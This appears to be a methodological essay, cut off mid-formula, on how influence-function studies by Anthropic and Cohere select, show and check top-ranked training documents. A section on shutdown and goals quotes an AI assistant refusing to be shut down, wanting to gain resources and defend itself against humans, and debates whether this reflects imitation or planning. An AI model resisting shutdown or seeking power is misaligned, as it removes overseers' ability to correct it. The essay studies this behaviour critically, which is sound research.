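# Top-influence training documents as evidence: how they are selected, shown and checked

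## Influence rankings and what readers of a private-corpus study can see

Researchers use training data attribution to try to trace a machine-learning model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. For a large language model, these examples are texts such as web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns from them by predicting each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. An attribution method takes one output of the finished model and gives each training document a score that estimates how much the document contributed to that output. Researchers then rank the documents by score and read the ones at the top.

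Some attribution methods train the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data and compare the results, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions avoid this by estimating a document's effect from the finished model alone. They come from Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The previous maximum was about 300 million. Most of that team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

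In one example from Grosse and colleagues, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. The training text they print as most influential for the 52-billion-parameter model is a passage of fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal, apparently lonely, pleads with the crew to stay. Another passage follows a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For an 810-million-parameter model, they print a paragraph about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and one about Israeli coalition politics, which share little with the conversation beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". They conclude from this and similar comparisons that larger models generalise at a more abstract level.

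Readers can see that the Hal passage relates to a machine that would rather stay switched on, but the conclusion is harder to judge because the passage came from a private corpus, meaning training data that only its developer can search or sample. The same is true of a second study, from the developer Cohere and University College London. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) argues from highly ranked documents that language models solve simple mathematical problems by applying procedures, and that this looks unlike retrieving stored answers. In both studies, a general claim about a model rests partly on documents that its developer selected and that outsiders cannot compare with the rest of the data. How strongly such documents can support the claim depends first on what the ranking measures.

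### What an influence score measures

In both studies, a query is a prompt together with a completion whose training origins are under investigation. In the shutdown example, the user's request is the prompt and the refusal is the completion. A document's influence score for a query estimates how much the log-probability of the completion, given the prompt, would have changed if the training data had contained one more copy of the document. A positive score means the extra copy would have made the completion more likely, and a negative score means less likely. To a first approximation, removing a copy has an equal and opposite effect, so people often read a high score as a measure of what the model would lose without the document.

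The formula multiplies three things together:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta} f(\theta)^{\top}\; \mathbf{H}^{-1}\; \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Here *z* is the training document and θ is the full set of trained model parameters. The function *f*(θ) is the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. 𝓛(*z*, θ) is the model's loss on the document, which is higher when the model predicts the document's tokens less well. ∇ with the subscript θ denotes a gradient, a list of the rates at which a quantity changes with each parameter. **H** is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. The superscript −1 denotes the inverse, and ⊤ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so that the product is a single number.

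The formula, read from right to left, follows a small change through the model. The negative of the document gradient gives the direction in which one more copy of the document would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian then adjusts the size of the push. The document moves the parameters very little where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the training data constrains them there, and further where the loss is nearly flat. Finally, the query gradient converts this movement into a change in the completion's log-probability. The product is strictly a rate of change per unit of weight on the document. One copy among *N* training documents has a weight of 1/*N*, so multiplying the product by 1/*N* gives the effect of a single copy, which is how Grosse and colleagues interpret the scores they print.

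Influence scores for large models are approximations. The Hessian has as many rows as the model has parameters, so both studies replace it with a compressed approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The scores also describe only the effects of small changes around the trained parameters. Whether they predict the results of a new training run must be tested experimentally.

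The score is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A score of 1 means one extra copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by *e*, about 2.72. A score of 0.1 would multiply the probability by about 1.105. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the document printed for the 52-billion-parameter model has a score of 0.055. If the model had given that completion a probability of 50 per cent, one more copy of the document would raise it to about 53 per cent.

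Even 0.1 is a high score in these studies. Among the highest scores that Grosse and colleagues report for eight queries on their largest model, values above 0.1 are rare and none exceeds 1. Some scores are higher on their smallest model, where a document about the band Nickelback reaches 2.57 on a query whose completion mentions Nickelback, which would amount to a thirteenfold increase in probability. A long completion typically carries far more than one nat of information, so its probability is very small and would remain so after increasing by a tenth. Grosse and colleagues infer that many documents together contribute to the probability of the completions they examined. The top-ranked document out of millions may therefore account for only a small part of the behaviour.

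The size of an influence score is not a direct measure of a document's relevance. Six of the queries in the Anthropic study contain famous passages or quotations, and the top documents for all six contain the passage itself. Yet for the largest model, the top document's score is 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and 0.009, fifty times smaller, for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. Length probably explains part of the gap, since the score covers the whole completion, and the Gettysburg completion has nearly fifty words while the Tolstoy one has nine.

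Ruis and colleagues adjust for differences of this kind by dividing each score by the information content of the completion, also in nats, so their scores express a change in log-probability per nat. If a document would raise the log-probability of a 20-nat completion by 0.1, it scores 0.1 on the Anthropic scale and 0.005 on the Cohere scale. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though they are based on the same formula.

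Scoring a document requires computing its gradient, and doing this for an entire corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining the model. Both teams save a great deal of compute by scoring many queries in one pass, since a document's gradient does not depend on the query. Even so, they can score only part of the corpus, called the candidate set. The top-*k* list for a query contains the *k* documents with the highest scores in that set. Grosse and colleagues say they have probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

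### The two studies

The Anthropic paper appeared in August 2023. It studies four models that Anthropic built for research, separately from the models behind Claude, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The candidate documents are 512-token sequences from the pretraining data, each a few hundred words long. For most experiments the team scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. For a few, they scanned only 10,000 sequences, selected because they shared words with the query. The queries include completing a factual sentence, writing code, solving word problems and playing a role in a conversation about AI.

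Many of the completions, including the refusal to be shut down, came from an AI assistant that did not run on any of the four models. The assistant was larger than all of them and had been fine-tuned, which means trained further to make a pretrained model conversational. The scores apply only to the four pretrained models, so Grosse and colleagues take them as evidence about how a response came to be in a model's initial repertoire, not about why the finished assistant chose it over other responses. They do not claim that the Hal passage is the reason Anthropic's assistant resisted shutdown. They also say that they do not know how far the results carry over to the full-sized model.

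The Cohere study followed in November 2024. Ruis and colleagues last revised it in March 2025 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that April. Its method comes from the Anthropic paper, with which it shares an author, Juhan Bae, but its design is narrower and more comparative. The team used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and the same training data, to score 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They included several documents from every pretraining batch, so the make-up of the candidate set resembles that of the corpus.

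Each model is given 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries. The factual queries ask, for instance, for the name and height of the tallest mountain in the world, and each model answers half of them correctly. Twenty of the reasoning queries, the same for both models, ask for the slope of the line between two points. The other twenty are two-step arithmetic problems for the smaller model, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and linear equations for the larger one. The completion includes the model's working, so a document can score highly by making the intermediate steps more likely. In a companion post, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues describe a further 20 control queries per model, which resemble the others on the surface but require neither reasoning nor recall. That makes 100 queries per model and, across the two models, 200 rankings of 5 million documents.

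These scores also combine gradients from two stages of training. Fine-tuned versions of the models generated the completions and were used to compute the query gradients, because they follow instructions much better than the base models. The document gradients came from the base models. The study does not cover the fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues defend this by arguing that fine-tuning of this kind mostly enhances abilities a model already has.

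### What outsiders received

Readers have Anthropic's paper, whose main text prints excerpts from influential sequences. In most cases it shows one for the smallest model and one for the largest, usually the highest-ranked sequence that survived a filter. Many excerpts appear with their scores, and some have colour shading that marks which tokens contributed most. One appendix prints the top ten sequences in full for the shutdown query, for both the smallest and the largest model, along with further sequences for a query about paperclips. Another gives the complete set of queries. A third contains summaries of the full sets of influential sequences for several queries, written by crowdworkers, who are paid by the task to read and describe documents. With these summaries, a reader can tally themes across a whole list instead of relying on one striking example, but only through someone else's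 description of each text. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a short account for general readers, retells a few of the paper's examples.

Ten sequences out of 10 million is one in a million. For most queries in the main text the proportion is smaller still.

Cohere released more material, and readers can work with more of it. The paper's supplement contains every query and completion, the keywords the team used to search documents for answers, the documents in which they found answers, and documents that show how to calculate a slope. According to Ruis and colleagues, it also includes the correlations between all queries. Each correlation measures how closely the scores of the 5 million documents agree for a pair of queries. Much of the paper's argument rests on these correlations, and a reader can inspect them without seeing the documents. The paper also prints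 the prompts the team used to have another language model classify documents. Ruis and colleagues checked their internal code against a public implementation of EK-FAC and found a correlation above 0.99 between the two sets of scores, which gives an outsider good reason to trust the arithmetic.

There is also an online demo, whose page was still up in October 2026. Visitors can pick a query for either model, sort the documents by score and open any of them to read all 512 tokens. The demo has only about 80 documents, with more promised. Ruis and colleagues describe them as "some of the top and bottom documents per query". Visitors can compare these documents across queries and see, for example, that one ranked high for one question ranks low for another. But the documents were chosen because they stood out in some ranking or contained something of interest, so they are not representative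 of the other 5 million.

Anyone can also download the final version of the 35-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. This version has had more training than the one in the study.

### What stays out of reach

Neither developer released the corpus or the candidate set, and a sceptical reader would need one or the other for most checks. The simplest check would be to read documents drawn at random. Web text is strange, and someone who has never read a few dozen random 512-token passages of it has little sense of how often an ordinary passage, read generously, would seem relevant to a given query.

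Readers also lack the base rate, the share of all candidate documents that have the property claimed of the top ones. Grosse and colleagues describe the texts at the top of the shutdown ranking as sharing a desire to go on living or operating in the face of death or farewell. If one sequence in a thousand fit that description, a scan of 10 million would contain 10,000 of them, and finding a few in the top ten would be less surprising than if the scan contained fifty. No published figure shows which is closer to the truth. In the Cohere paper, Ruis and colleagues do make such a comparison for document sources. They report that material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is about ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in a random draw from the pretraining data. But the comparison covers broad sources such as code or Wikipedia, and the paper gives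 no equivalent figure for documents that explain how to compute a slope.

Outsiders cannot rerank the documents either, whether to check if a plain word-matching search would find the same texts or to see what happens when the calculation covers different layers of the network. The choice of layers can change what a reader sees. When Grosse and colleagues used only the upper or only the lower layers for the inflation query, they got top documents containing the phrase "consumer price index". With only the middle layers, they got one that discusses economic indicators without using that phrase. The public 35-billion-parameter model does not help much, because it is the wrong version and comes without training documents to score. Ruis and colleagues needed 100,000 pretraining documents just to estimate the curvature in the formula.

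Readers can't run new queries for the same reason. It would be useful to know whether Hal still ranks highly when the assistant cheerfully agrees to be shut down, or when the user words the question differently, but an outsider can only ask Anthropic. Readers also can't see the middle of a ranking or, for most queries, even the eleventh document. The most direct check is to remove the top documents, train again and see whether the behaviour changes, but few readers have the corpus, training set-up and budget to do this.

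## Which claims a list of top documents could support

Supporting some claims about a model requires very little of what Anthropic and Cohere kept private, while supporting others requires nearly all of it. The claim that the Hal passage scores high for the shutdown refusal is about one document, but the claim that the model refuses because it imitates science fiction is about how a network with 52 billion parameters works. The same printed excerpt can accompany both claims, and a reader who finds it convincing can move from one to the other without noticing. It helps to ask what result would prove each claim wrong.

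| Claim | What would refute it | What it needs besides the printed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: a document of this kind scores high for this query | A corrected calculation in which the document no longer scores high | The document's score and rank, and the size of the candidate set |
| Frequency: most top documents are of this kind | A count of the whole top-*k* list that falls short | The complete list, a fixed definition of the kind, and the base rate |
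| Comparison: larger models draw on more abstract documents | No difference, or the opposite one, once someone compiles both lists in the same way | Complete lists for each model, and a measure of abstractness |
| Absence: no document of kind X appears | A single document of kind X | Evidence that the search would have found one |
| Mechanism: the model imitates, or does not retrieve | A result that a rival mechanism predicts and this one does not | Experiments or statistics on which the mechanisms disagree |

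### From one document to a pattern

A printed document is nearly enough to establish an existence claim. The reader has to trust the developer's calculation, but the rest of the corpus hardly matters. Such a claim can still be informative. For example, the printed passage about the man in the desert never mentions AI but is near the top of the shutdown ranking, which shows that a text can score high for an AI's refusal without being about AI. The ranking doesn't show why the passage scores high.

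Frequency claims are easy to confuse with existence claims, because words like "often" fit both. In their abstract, Ruis and colleagues write that the influential documents for reasoning questions "often contain procedural knowledge". Their clearest evidence comes from the 20 slope questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, appeared in the top 100 for every question, 51 times in total. Those appearances fill only about 2.5 per cent of the 2,000 places in the lists, and they come from just eight different documents. For the smaller model, 18 such documents made 38 appearances across 16 of the 20 questions. So nearly every question has such a document near the top, but the great majority of top documents are something else. A frequency claim needs a fixed definition to be meaningful, because a looser definition gives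 larger numbers. When the team had another language model label the top 500 documents, it applied labels such as "similar arithmetic operations on similar numbers" far more often.

Readers of the Anthropic study mostly have to trust the developer's account of how often each kind of document appears among the top sequences. In one query, the assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is the prime minister of Canada. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 50 sequences for the largest model contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies, while all of the top 50 for the smallest model contain words from the query, such as "Nickelback". The paper prints only one sequence from each set of 50, so a reader can confirm that satire appears but not how much of it there is.

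The Bieber query is also used to support the claim that larger models generalise more abstractly than smaller ones. Pairs of excerpts illustrate this well, but someone chose the pairs, and readers judge what is "abstract" after seeing them. How well the claim holds also depends on the kind of query. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top sequences often contain the information needed.

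A better test in the same paper doesn't require anyone to read the documents. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for one about the composition of water, translated the two queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English sequences against the translations. Their influence almost vanished on the 810-million-parameter model, but it grew with model size across the four models. Word overlap cannot explain influence between English and Korean, so the influence must come from something more general. The measurements could have shown no such influence, though the test covers only two queries and one form of abstraction.

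A difference between two models' rankings is weaker evidence. The two Cohere models share 36 prompts, and the correlation between their scores on them averages 0.02, almost none. Ruis and colleagues connect this to Anthropic's finding about abstraction. The low correlation shows that the two models rank the same 5 million documents very differently, but not which ranking is more abstract. Noise in the scores would also lower the correlation.

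### Documents that do not appear

A printed list of top documents cannot establish an absence claim on its own. A single counterexample would refute the claim, and the search may have missed one. Whoever makes the claim has to show that the search would have found such a document if it existed.

Grosse and colleagues looked for copying in numerous answers from the assistant. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence or followed the flow of ideas of a whole paragraph. They searched the candidate sets selected by a word-matching filter, since a copied passage would share many words with its source. They also ran a positive control, which is a test on a case where the answer is already known to be yes. They scanned for the sources of the six queries with famous passages and found the passages every time.

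The control is fairly easy, though. For the famous quotations, each of the top 100 sequences contains a near-identical passage, so the scan had at least a hundred chances to find one. A forum post that occurs once in the corpus would give it at most one chance, and none if the post fell outside the candidate set. The evidence against copying is therefore good for widely repeated text and weaker for rare text. The paper concludes that typical answers are unlikely to result from direct copying, which does not rule out the copying of rare text. It adds that the model may have memorised sequences in subtler ways that its methods could not detect.

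### Explaining how the model works

A list of top documents gives the least support to claims about mechanism. It identifies texts that would make the completion more likely, but it doesn't show what the network computes when it produces the completion. Two quite different computations may draw on the same texts.

A list of top documents can suggest a hypothesis to test. Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the top sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the office consistently came before the name. To find out whether the order mattered, they wrote artificial training sequences about an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed the influence each one would have. Reworded sequences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell, and deleting the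 words about the presidency made no further difference. The remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from any link between the man and the office.

Here the team changed one feature at a time and could see the effect of each change. Even so, they say that the result describes influence functions and that full training might still teach a model to generalise across word orders. They ran no similar experiment to test their explanation of the assistant's role-playing.

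### Imitation or planning in the shutdown answer

The argument draws on three queries. In the first, the assistant refuses to be shut down. In the second, a user asks about the assistant's goals, and it says it wants to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against humans. In the third, a user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and suggests that the assistant think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down.

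Grosse and colleagues describe a range of explanations for why a model might resist shutdown. At one end, the model might combine phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. At the other, it might simulate a character in great psychological detail, or run a planning algorithm to work out how that character could best achieve its aims. In between, it might have learned how certain kinds of agent tend to behave without understanding why. The difference matters in practice because a model that imitates stories about machines should resist shutdown when a conversation resembles such a story, while a model that plans might resist whenever shutdown would interfere with a goal.

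Their case for imitation begins with the top-ranked documents for the 52-billion-parameter model. For the shutdown query, these documents were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a lifelike way, often with some desire to preserve itself. For the other two queries, they were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of the articles discuss the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclip production at humanity's expense. They found no near-identical sentences, and concluded that the model imitates at a high level of abstraction and also learns from explicit descriptions of how such agents behave.

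If the model's wish to avoid shutdown had come from planning, as an instrumental subgoal (an intermediate aim that serves some further goal), they say one might expect influential training sequences about complex plans. They saw none. But they add that a model might have learned to plan from a great many examples, with no single one influential enough to reach the top. Finally, they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than an explanation requires. Since the results strongly support imitation, they see no need to assume planning as well.

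How much the missing documents count for depends on how likely they would be to go missing if the model did plan. A reader should shift the odds in favour of imitation by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{no planning texts at the top} \mid \text{imitation})}{P(\text{no planning texts at the top} \mid \text{planning})}$$

Suppose an imitating model would be certain to show no planning texts at the top. If a planning model would still have an 80 per cent chance of showing none, the ratio is 1.25, and a reader who began at even odds should move to about 56 per cent for imitation. If that chance were only 20 per cent, the ratio would be 5 and the reader should move to about 83 per cent. The caveat about scattered influence is one reason to think the chance is high. Another is that Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, the groups of connected components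 that carry out a computation inside a network, because the method considers only small changes around the finished model. They also calculate influence only through the network's feed-forward layers and leave out the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. An ability to plan could well depend on circuits of this kind, so the method might overlook how planning arose, and its failure to find planning texts isn't much evidence for imitation.

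The argument also requires a clear distinction between texts about planning and texts that a model could imitate, but one of the printed documents fits both descriptions. The sequence shown for the query about the assistant's goals uses instrumental reasoning. It explains that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A model might learn from this passage that AIs in texts say they want to survive, or it might learn to infer that anything with a goal needs to survive to achieve it. The document's high score is compatible with either possibility.

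The argument therefore rests mostly on Occam's razor. That is reasonable here, and in 2023 the team considered elaborate planning "rather implausible at current capability levels". But this judgement comes before looking at any ranking, and the ranking adds little to it. Occam's razor is also a weaker argument for a model that can already plan in other tasks, since planning would then be no extra assumption.

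The argument supports the conclusion that these three answers can be explained without planning, but it doesn't show that planning played no part. In the section on role-playing, Grosse and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" against planning and say they cannot rule it out. In the introduction's list of findings, they go further than the evidence allows and describe the results as "suggesting that the behaviors result from imitation rather than sophisticated planning".

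A positive control would have helped, as it did for copying. The team could have taken a query whose completion clearly requires a plan, on a subject without stories about rebellious machines, and checked whether texts about planning reached the top of the ranking. The absence of such texts from the shutdown ranking would mean almost nothing unless they reached the top in this test.

### Whether reasoning is unlike retrieval

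Ruis and colleagues describe in advance the pattern of influence they expect from each of two mechanisms. If a model retrieves an answer, a limited set of specific documents should contribute a lot and most others very little. If it applies a general procedure, many documents should each contribute a little, and the same document should help with many different questions. They conclude that reasoning resembles applying a general procedure, partly because answers to the factual questions often appear in the top 500 documents, while answers to the reasoning questions almost never do.

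They also raise a rival explanation that would reverse the conclusion. The models might depend on documents so rare that a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens contains none of the important ones for any of the 60 reasoning questions. The rankings would then compare only relatively uninfluential documents, and in the full corpus, documents containing the answers might well rank highest.

They consider this unlikely for three reasons. First, the top documents look highly relevant, and the answers to many reasoning steps appear in the sample but don't rank high. Second, scores correlate across questions within the same task. Third, the patterns do not hold for the control queries, whose prompts contain the answer. They also argue that a model is unlikely to need rare documents for something as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

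Readers could check only the relevance of the top documents against the texts themselves. That relevance is weak evidence against the rival explanation, that the sample is missing the decisive documents. If they were missing, other documents would rank at the top, and for a question about slopes, those would probably be documents about slopes. The top documents would therefore look relevant whether or not the sample included the decisive ones.

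Reading a single top-ranked document may not show whether it was influential because it contains an answer or because it demonstrates a procedure. For the problem (5 − 3) × 12, the smaller model's second-ranked document, shown in the appendix, is a worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations. In one of its solutions, (5 − 3) becomes 2, so the worksheet contains both the answer to the first step and the procedure for the whole problem. The other rankings favour the procedural explanation, because the same worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

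The answers that failed to rank high are stronger evidence, because they concern documents that the sample did contain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team found 43 documents with answers to reasoning steps, nine of them in the top 0.02 per cent of the ranking. Outsiders can read examples in the supplement, but the evidence rests on the count, which came from a search that only Cohere could carry out. The count is much less helpful for the larger model, for which the team found just seven such documents, four of them in the top 0.02 per cent. They probably searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest, which would inflate that share, but seven documents are too few to support a firm conclusion either way. They found no complete answer to any of the larger model's reasoning questions, so they could not observe how one would rank.

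Even for the smaller model, a document containing the sum can score low because the model has already memorised it and has almost nothing left to learn. If the model already gives "3" a probability of 0.999 after "7 − 4 =", an extra document can raise the log-probability of that token by only about 0.001 nats. The score then depends mainly on parts of the completion where the model is less certain, such as the wording and layout of the steps. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers themselves hardly seem to drive the correlations between questions.

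Those correlations and the comparison with control queries are aggregates over all 5 million scores, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of a document. They are good evidence that the sampled documents contain something useful across slope questions, beyond the word "slope". For linear equations, the appendix attributes the correlations mainly to superficial features, so the slope questions are the only reasoning task that supports the claim for the larger model. Code and StackExchange are also over-represented in the rankings for the control queries, so their over-representation doesn't distinguish reasoning from the surface features of reasoning questions. Correlations within the sample can't rule out a decisive document outside it, and a general procedure and a few rare, specific documents could both contribute to the same answer.

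The remark about simple arithmetic is a persuasive argument against reliance on rare documents, but sums with small numbers are everywhere in web text. A model could have memorised them from thousands of common documents, each with a tiny influence, and the result would look much like that of a general procedure. For the larger model, Ruis and colleagues found positive influence slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what one would expect if retrieval relies on a few documents. They allow that this may be noise, but suggest a similar explanation, that a model perhaps has to see a fact many times to memorise it. If so, a broad spread of influence can't distinguish a procedure from retrieval.

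For slope questions, the evidence favours a shared procedure in that documents useful for one question are useful for others, and some of them state the formula. It doesn't settle whether the model then calculates 47 − 28 or recalls the answer. At the end of their discussion, Ruis and colleagues make a more modest claim than their title does, which is that it appears possible, in principle, for a language model to produce its reasoning steps by combining information from procedurally related documents. This is closer to a claim that such reasoning can occur, and their evidence supports it better than it supports the title.

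Cohere could test the rare-document explanation without scoring the whole corpus. A text search could find every document that contains the exact calculations in the two models' 80 reasoning completions, much as Anthropic's word-matching filter did for copied passages. The team would then need to compute influence scores only for those documents.

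## Judging whether a printed document is relevant

Someone has to read the top-ranked documents and classify each one before anyone can count the science fiction or the procedural texts among them. That reader usually knows the query and that the document scored high, and has no low-scoring document to compare it with. This makes it easy to find a connection between the document and the query, whether or not that connection has anything to do with the score.

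A passage of 512 tokens has a subject, a genre, a tone and dozens of distinctive words, and often a second subject because unrelated texts are run together in web data. Any of these might match something in the query. Suppose a reader would accept any one of 20 links, and each occurs independently in 5 per cent of random passages. About 64 per cent of random passages (1 − 0.95²⁰) would then have at least one link. The reader would not notice being lenient, because only the link that fits comes to mind.

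### The shutdown documents

Grosse and colleagues introduce the shutdown result with the Hal passage, the passage about the man in the desert, and a dialogue between the parts of a sick body, and they see the same desire to go on in all three. In the dialogue, Body, Brain, Bowels, Depression and Anxiety bicker through a day of chronic illness. Depression asks whether they could lie still enough to stop breathing, and the writer says only near the end that they always make it through. The man in the desert first resolves to face his end, then drinks wiper fluid so that he can speak to a snake.

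The will to live is a reasonable theme for these three passages, but conversation with something that does not normally talk fits at least as well. The passages involve conversations with a ship, a snake and a set of organs, and in the query a person talks to a machine.

The three passages also come from two different searches. The illness dialogue ranked first in the small candidate set from the word-matching filter. In the main scan, the third-ranked document is a conversation between a triangle, a square and a circle about whether a one-dimensional world could exist. The other seven are:

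- a hostile commentary on a US intelligence report about jihadism
- a script of a chatbot's stock replies about emotions
- a story in which aliens consider whether to let humanity continue existing
- a story about a home assistant that won't unlock the door for its owner
- an account of a truck sold for a voucher that turned out to be worthless
- a forum thread in which people question a visiting machine
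- an argument that nobody can be made to donate bone marrow or the use of a uterus

Of the ten documents, Hal and the desert clearly fit the theme of wanting to go on. A generous reader could also count the aliens' threat and the forum thread, where one commenter asks for a copy of their own memory and personality for safekeeping, which makes four. The appendix describes the list more broadly, as touching on survival instincts and interactions with AI systems, which adds the chatbot script and the home assistant. A reader could also add the bone marrow argument because the user in the query asks for consent, bringing the total to seven, though no single theme covers them all.

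Some of the documents also share wording with the completion. The story about the aliens contains the phrase "continue existing", which Grosse and colleagues treat as a superficial overlap when it occurs in the smallest model's documents. The jihadism commentary quotes a phrase about "dependence on the continuation of" certain conflicts, which is similar to the assistant's statement that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment".

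A reader who wants to find a connection to the query could find one even in the smallest model's documents, which Grosse and colleagues call vaguely related to the query, if at all. One is about Anglican churches in America after the Church of England had lost its place there, another is about an Israeli government that has lost its majority, and a third is about NATO growing after the Cold War. The reader could say that each institution is trying to carry on after the arrangement that justified it has ended, which is close to the position of an assistant whose experiment is over.

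Grosse and colleagues had a good reason to reject this kind of reading. When they calculated the influence of each token, most of it usually fell on the overlapping words. They could not have learned this from the text alone. For the largest model, someone could go further by rewriting the Hal passage with a human officer in place of the computer, or deleting the line about enjoying work with human beings, and then recomputing the score. Grosse and colleagues have already used altered sentences to study word order, and they propose more experiments of this type.

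### The crowdworker study

To supplement their own reading, Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to review documents for seven of their most frequently used queries, not including the shutdown query. For each query, the workers read the six most influential sequences for each of three models, with 52 billion, 6.4 billion and 810 million parameters, which made 126 pairs of query and document. They summarised each document and described in about a sentence how it related to the query. Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found a majority of the sequences relevant.

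The instructions made that result likely. They told workers that the texts came from a chatbot's training data, that experiments suggested the texts may have influenced how the chatbot handled the query, and that the workers' task was to help explain why and how. They added that some connections "might be subtle" and asked workers to say so if a text seemed completely irrelevant. A conscientious worker would therefore assume that a link existed and look for it.

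The appendix describes the documents only as the most influential ones for each query and doesn't mention mixing in random documents. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often a worker would have connected an arbitrary passage to the query. It also prints only one answer per query-document pair, so readers can't tell whether two workers would have agreed.

Workers answered in their own words, so the counts are a little subjective. The table below sorts the answers by their wording. The middle column holds answers that name a link but call it indirect, unclear, tenuous or the only link. Another reader might move a few entries in or out of that column.

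| Model | No connection | Connection with a reservation | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| 6.4 billion parameters | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| 810 million parameters | 7 | 4 | 31 |

The counts support the statement that most sequences were relevant, but this holds for all three models. Grosse and colleagues say the smallest model's top sequences tend to share only short strings of words with the query, yet workers found a connection to the query in 35 of the 42. Five of the other seven come from a single query about a babysitter's pay, for which most of the top documents are computer code. The tables include sequences that the paper's main text would usually leave out because their influence comes from only a few tokens. Excluding that query, workers found no connection for two of the smallest model's 36 documents and one of the largest model's. For the query about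 the first US president, the smallest model's documents look more relevant than the largest model's. All six of the smallest model's documents mention presidents or presidential candidates, while the largest model's six include a piece about *Doctor Who* and one about Islamic education and halal food.

The workers' answers suggest that even a weak connection counted as relevant. One worker connected a jumble of headlines and location services to a question about a bullet through the words "distance", "straight line", "directions" and "fly". Another connected a list of French plumbing phrases to the babysitter's wages because it included "How much do you charge?" The workers diligently answered the question they were given, but their answers would be poor evidence that a model had learned anything from the texts.

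The workers' descriptions are more useful for identifying the kind of link than for counting links. In one query, the assistant refuses to trade a little harmlessness for more helpfulness. Workers noted that several of the largest model's documents discuss the goals or development of AI. For two of the smallest model's documents, the link they gave was the phrase "race to the bottom". For this query, the descriptions support the claim that the larger model draws on more abstract connections.

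### Keywords, labels and manual checks at Cohere

For many of their documents, Ruis and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the document contained the answer to the query. They first searched the top 100 documents for keywords. For the equation 5*x* + 21 = 91, the keywords range from "91 minus 21" down to "14" and "5". The team then read the documents that matched at least one keyword. This loose search catches almost any answer written in digits, but it also produces many false alarms. It would miss a calculation with its numbers spelled out as words, and it doesn't cover documents ranked below the top 100.

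Next, they had Command R+, a more capable Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, look for answers in the top 500 documents for each query. Under the prompt's definition, a story containing the sum 4 + 2 = 6 would answer the question 4 + 2, but the rearranged calculation 6 − 2 = 4 would not. The model had to copy out the passage with the answer, and they checked its positive results by hand. Command R+ found every answer they had already found manually, and some more. The manual check removes false positives, but it can't recover answers that Command R+ missed between ranks 101 and 500, which the keyword search did not cover.

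Given a separate prompt, Command R+ described how each of the top 500 documents for a reasoning query related to that query. It chose one or more labels from a set list and supported them with quotations. For arithmetic, the labels include similar operations on similar numbers, similar operations on other numbers, step-by-step reasoning, several kinds of code, similar formatting and superficial similarities. Command R+ could also make up a label or, if nothing fitted, answer "no relation".

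This has clear advantages over the open question that Anthropic's workers answered. The language model judges every document against the same list of labels, outsiders can read the definitions, and weak links have their own label. But the prompt's wording, "How is the document related to the query?", again implies that the document is related. The labels are also broad. Two of them together cover similar arithmetic on numbers of any size, so an ordinary invoice might qualify. A language model that misinterprets a label may also repeat the mistake across all 20,000 pairs of reasoning query and document for each Cohere model, whereas careless people make scattered mistakes.

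A machine rater could easily label 500 random documents for each query as well. This would only double the work, and it would show how often each label fits a document that the ranking did not select.

### When eight out of ten means little

Suppose a rater calls eight of the top ten documents relevant. If the ranking had nothing to do with relevance, the top ten would be equivalent to ten random draws. The chance of eight or more "relevant" verdicts would be

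$$P(X \ge 8)=\sum_{i=8}^{10}\binom{10}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{10-i}$$

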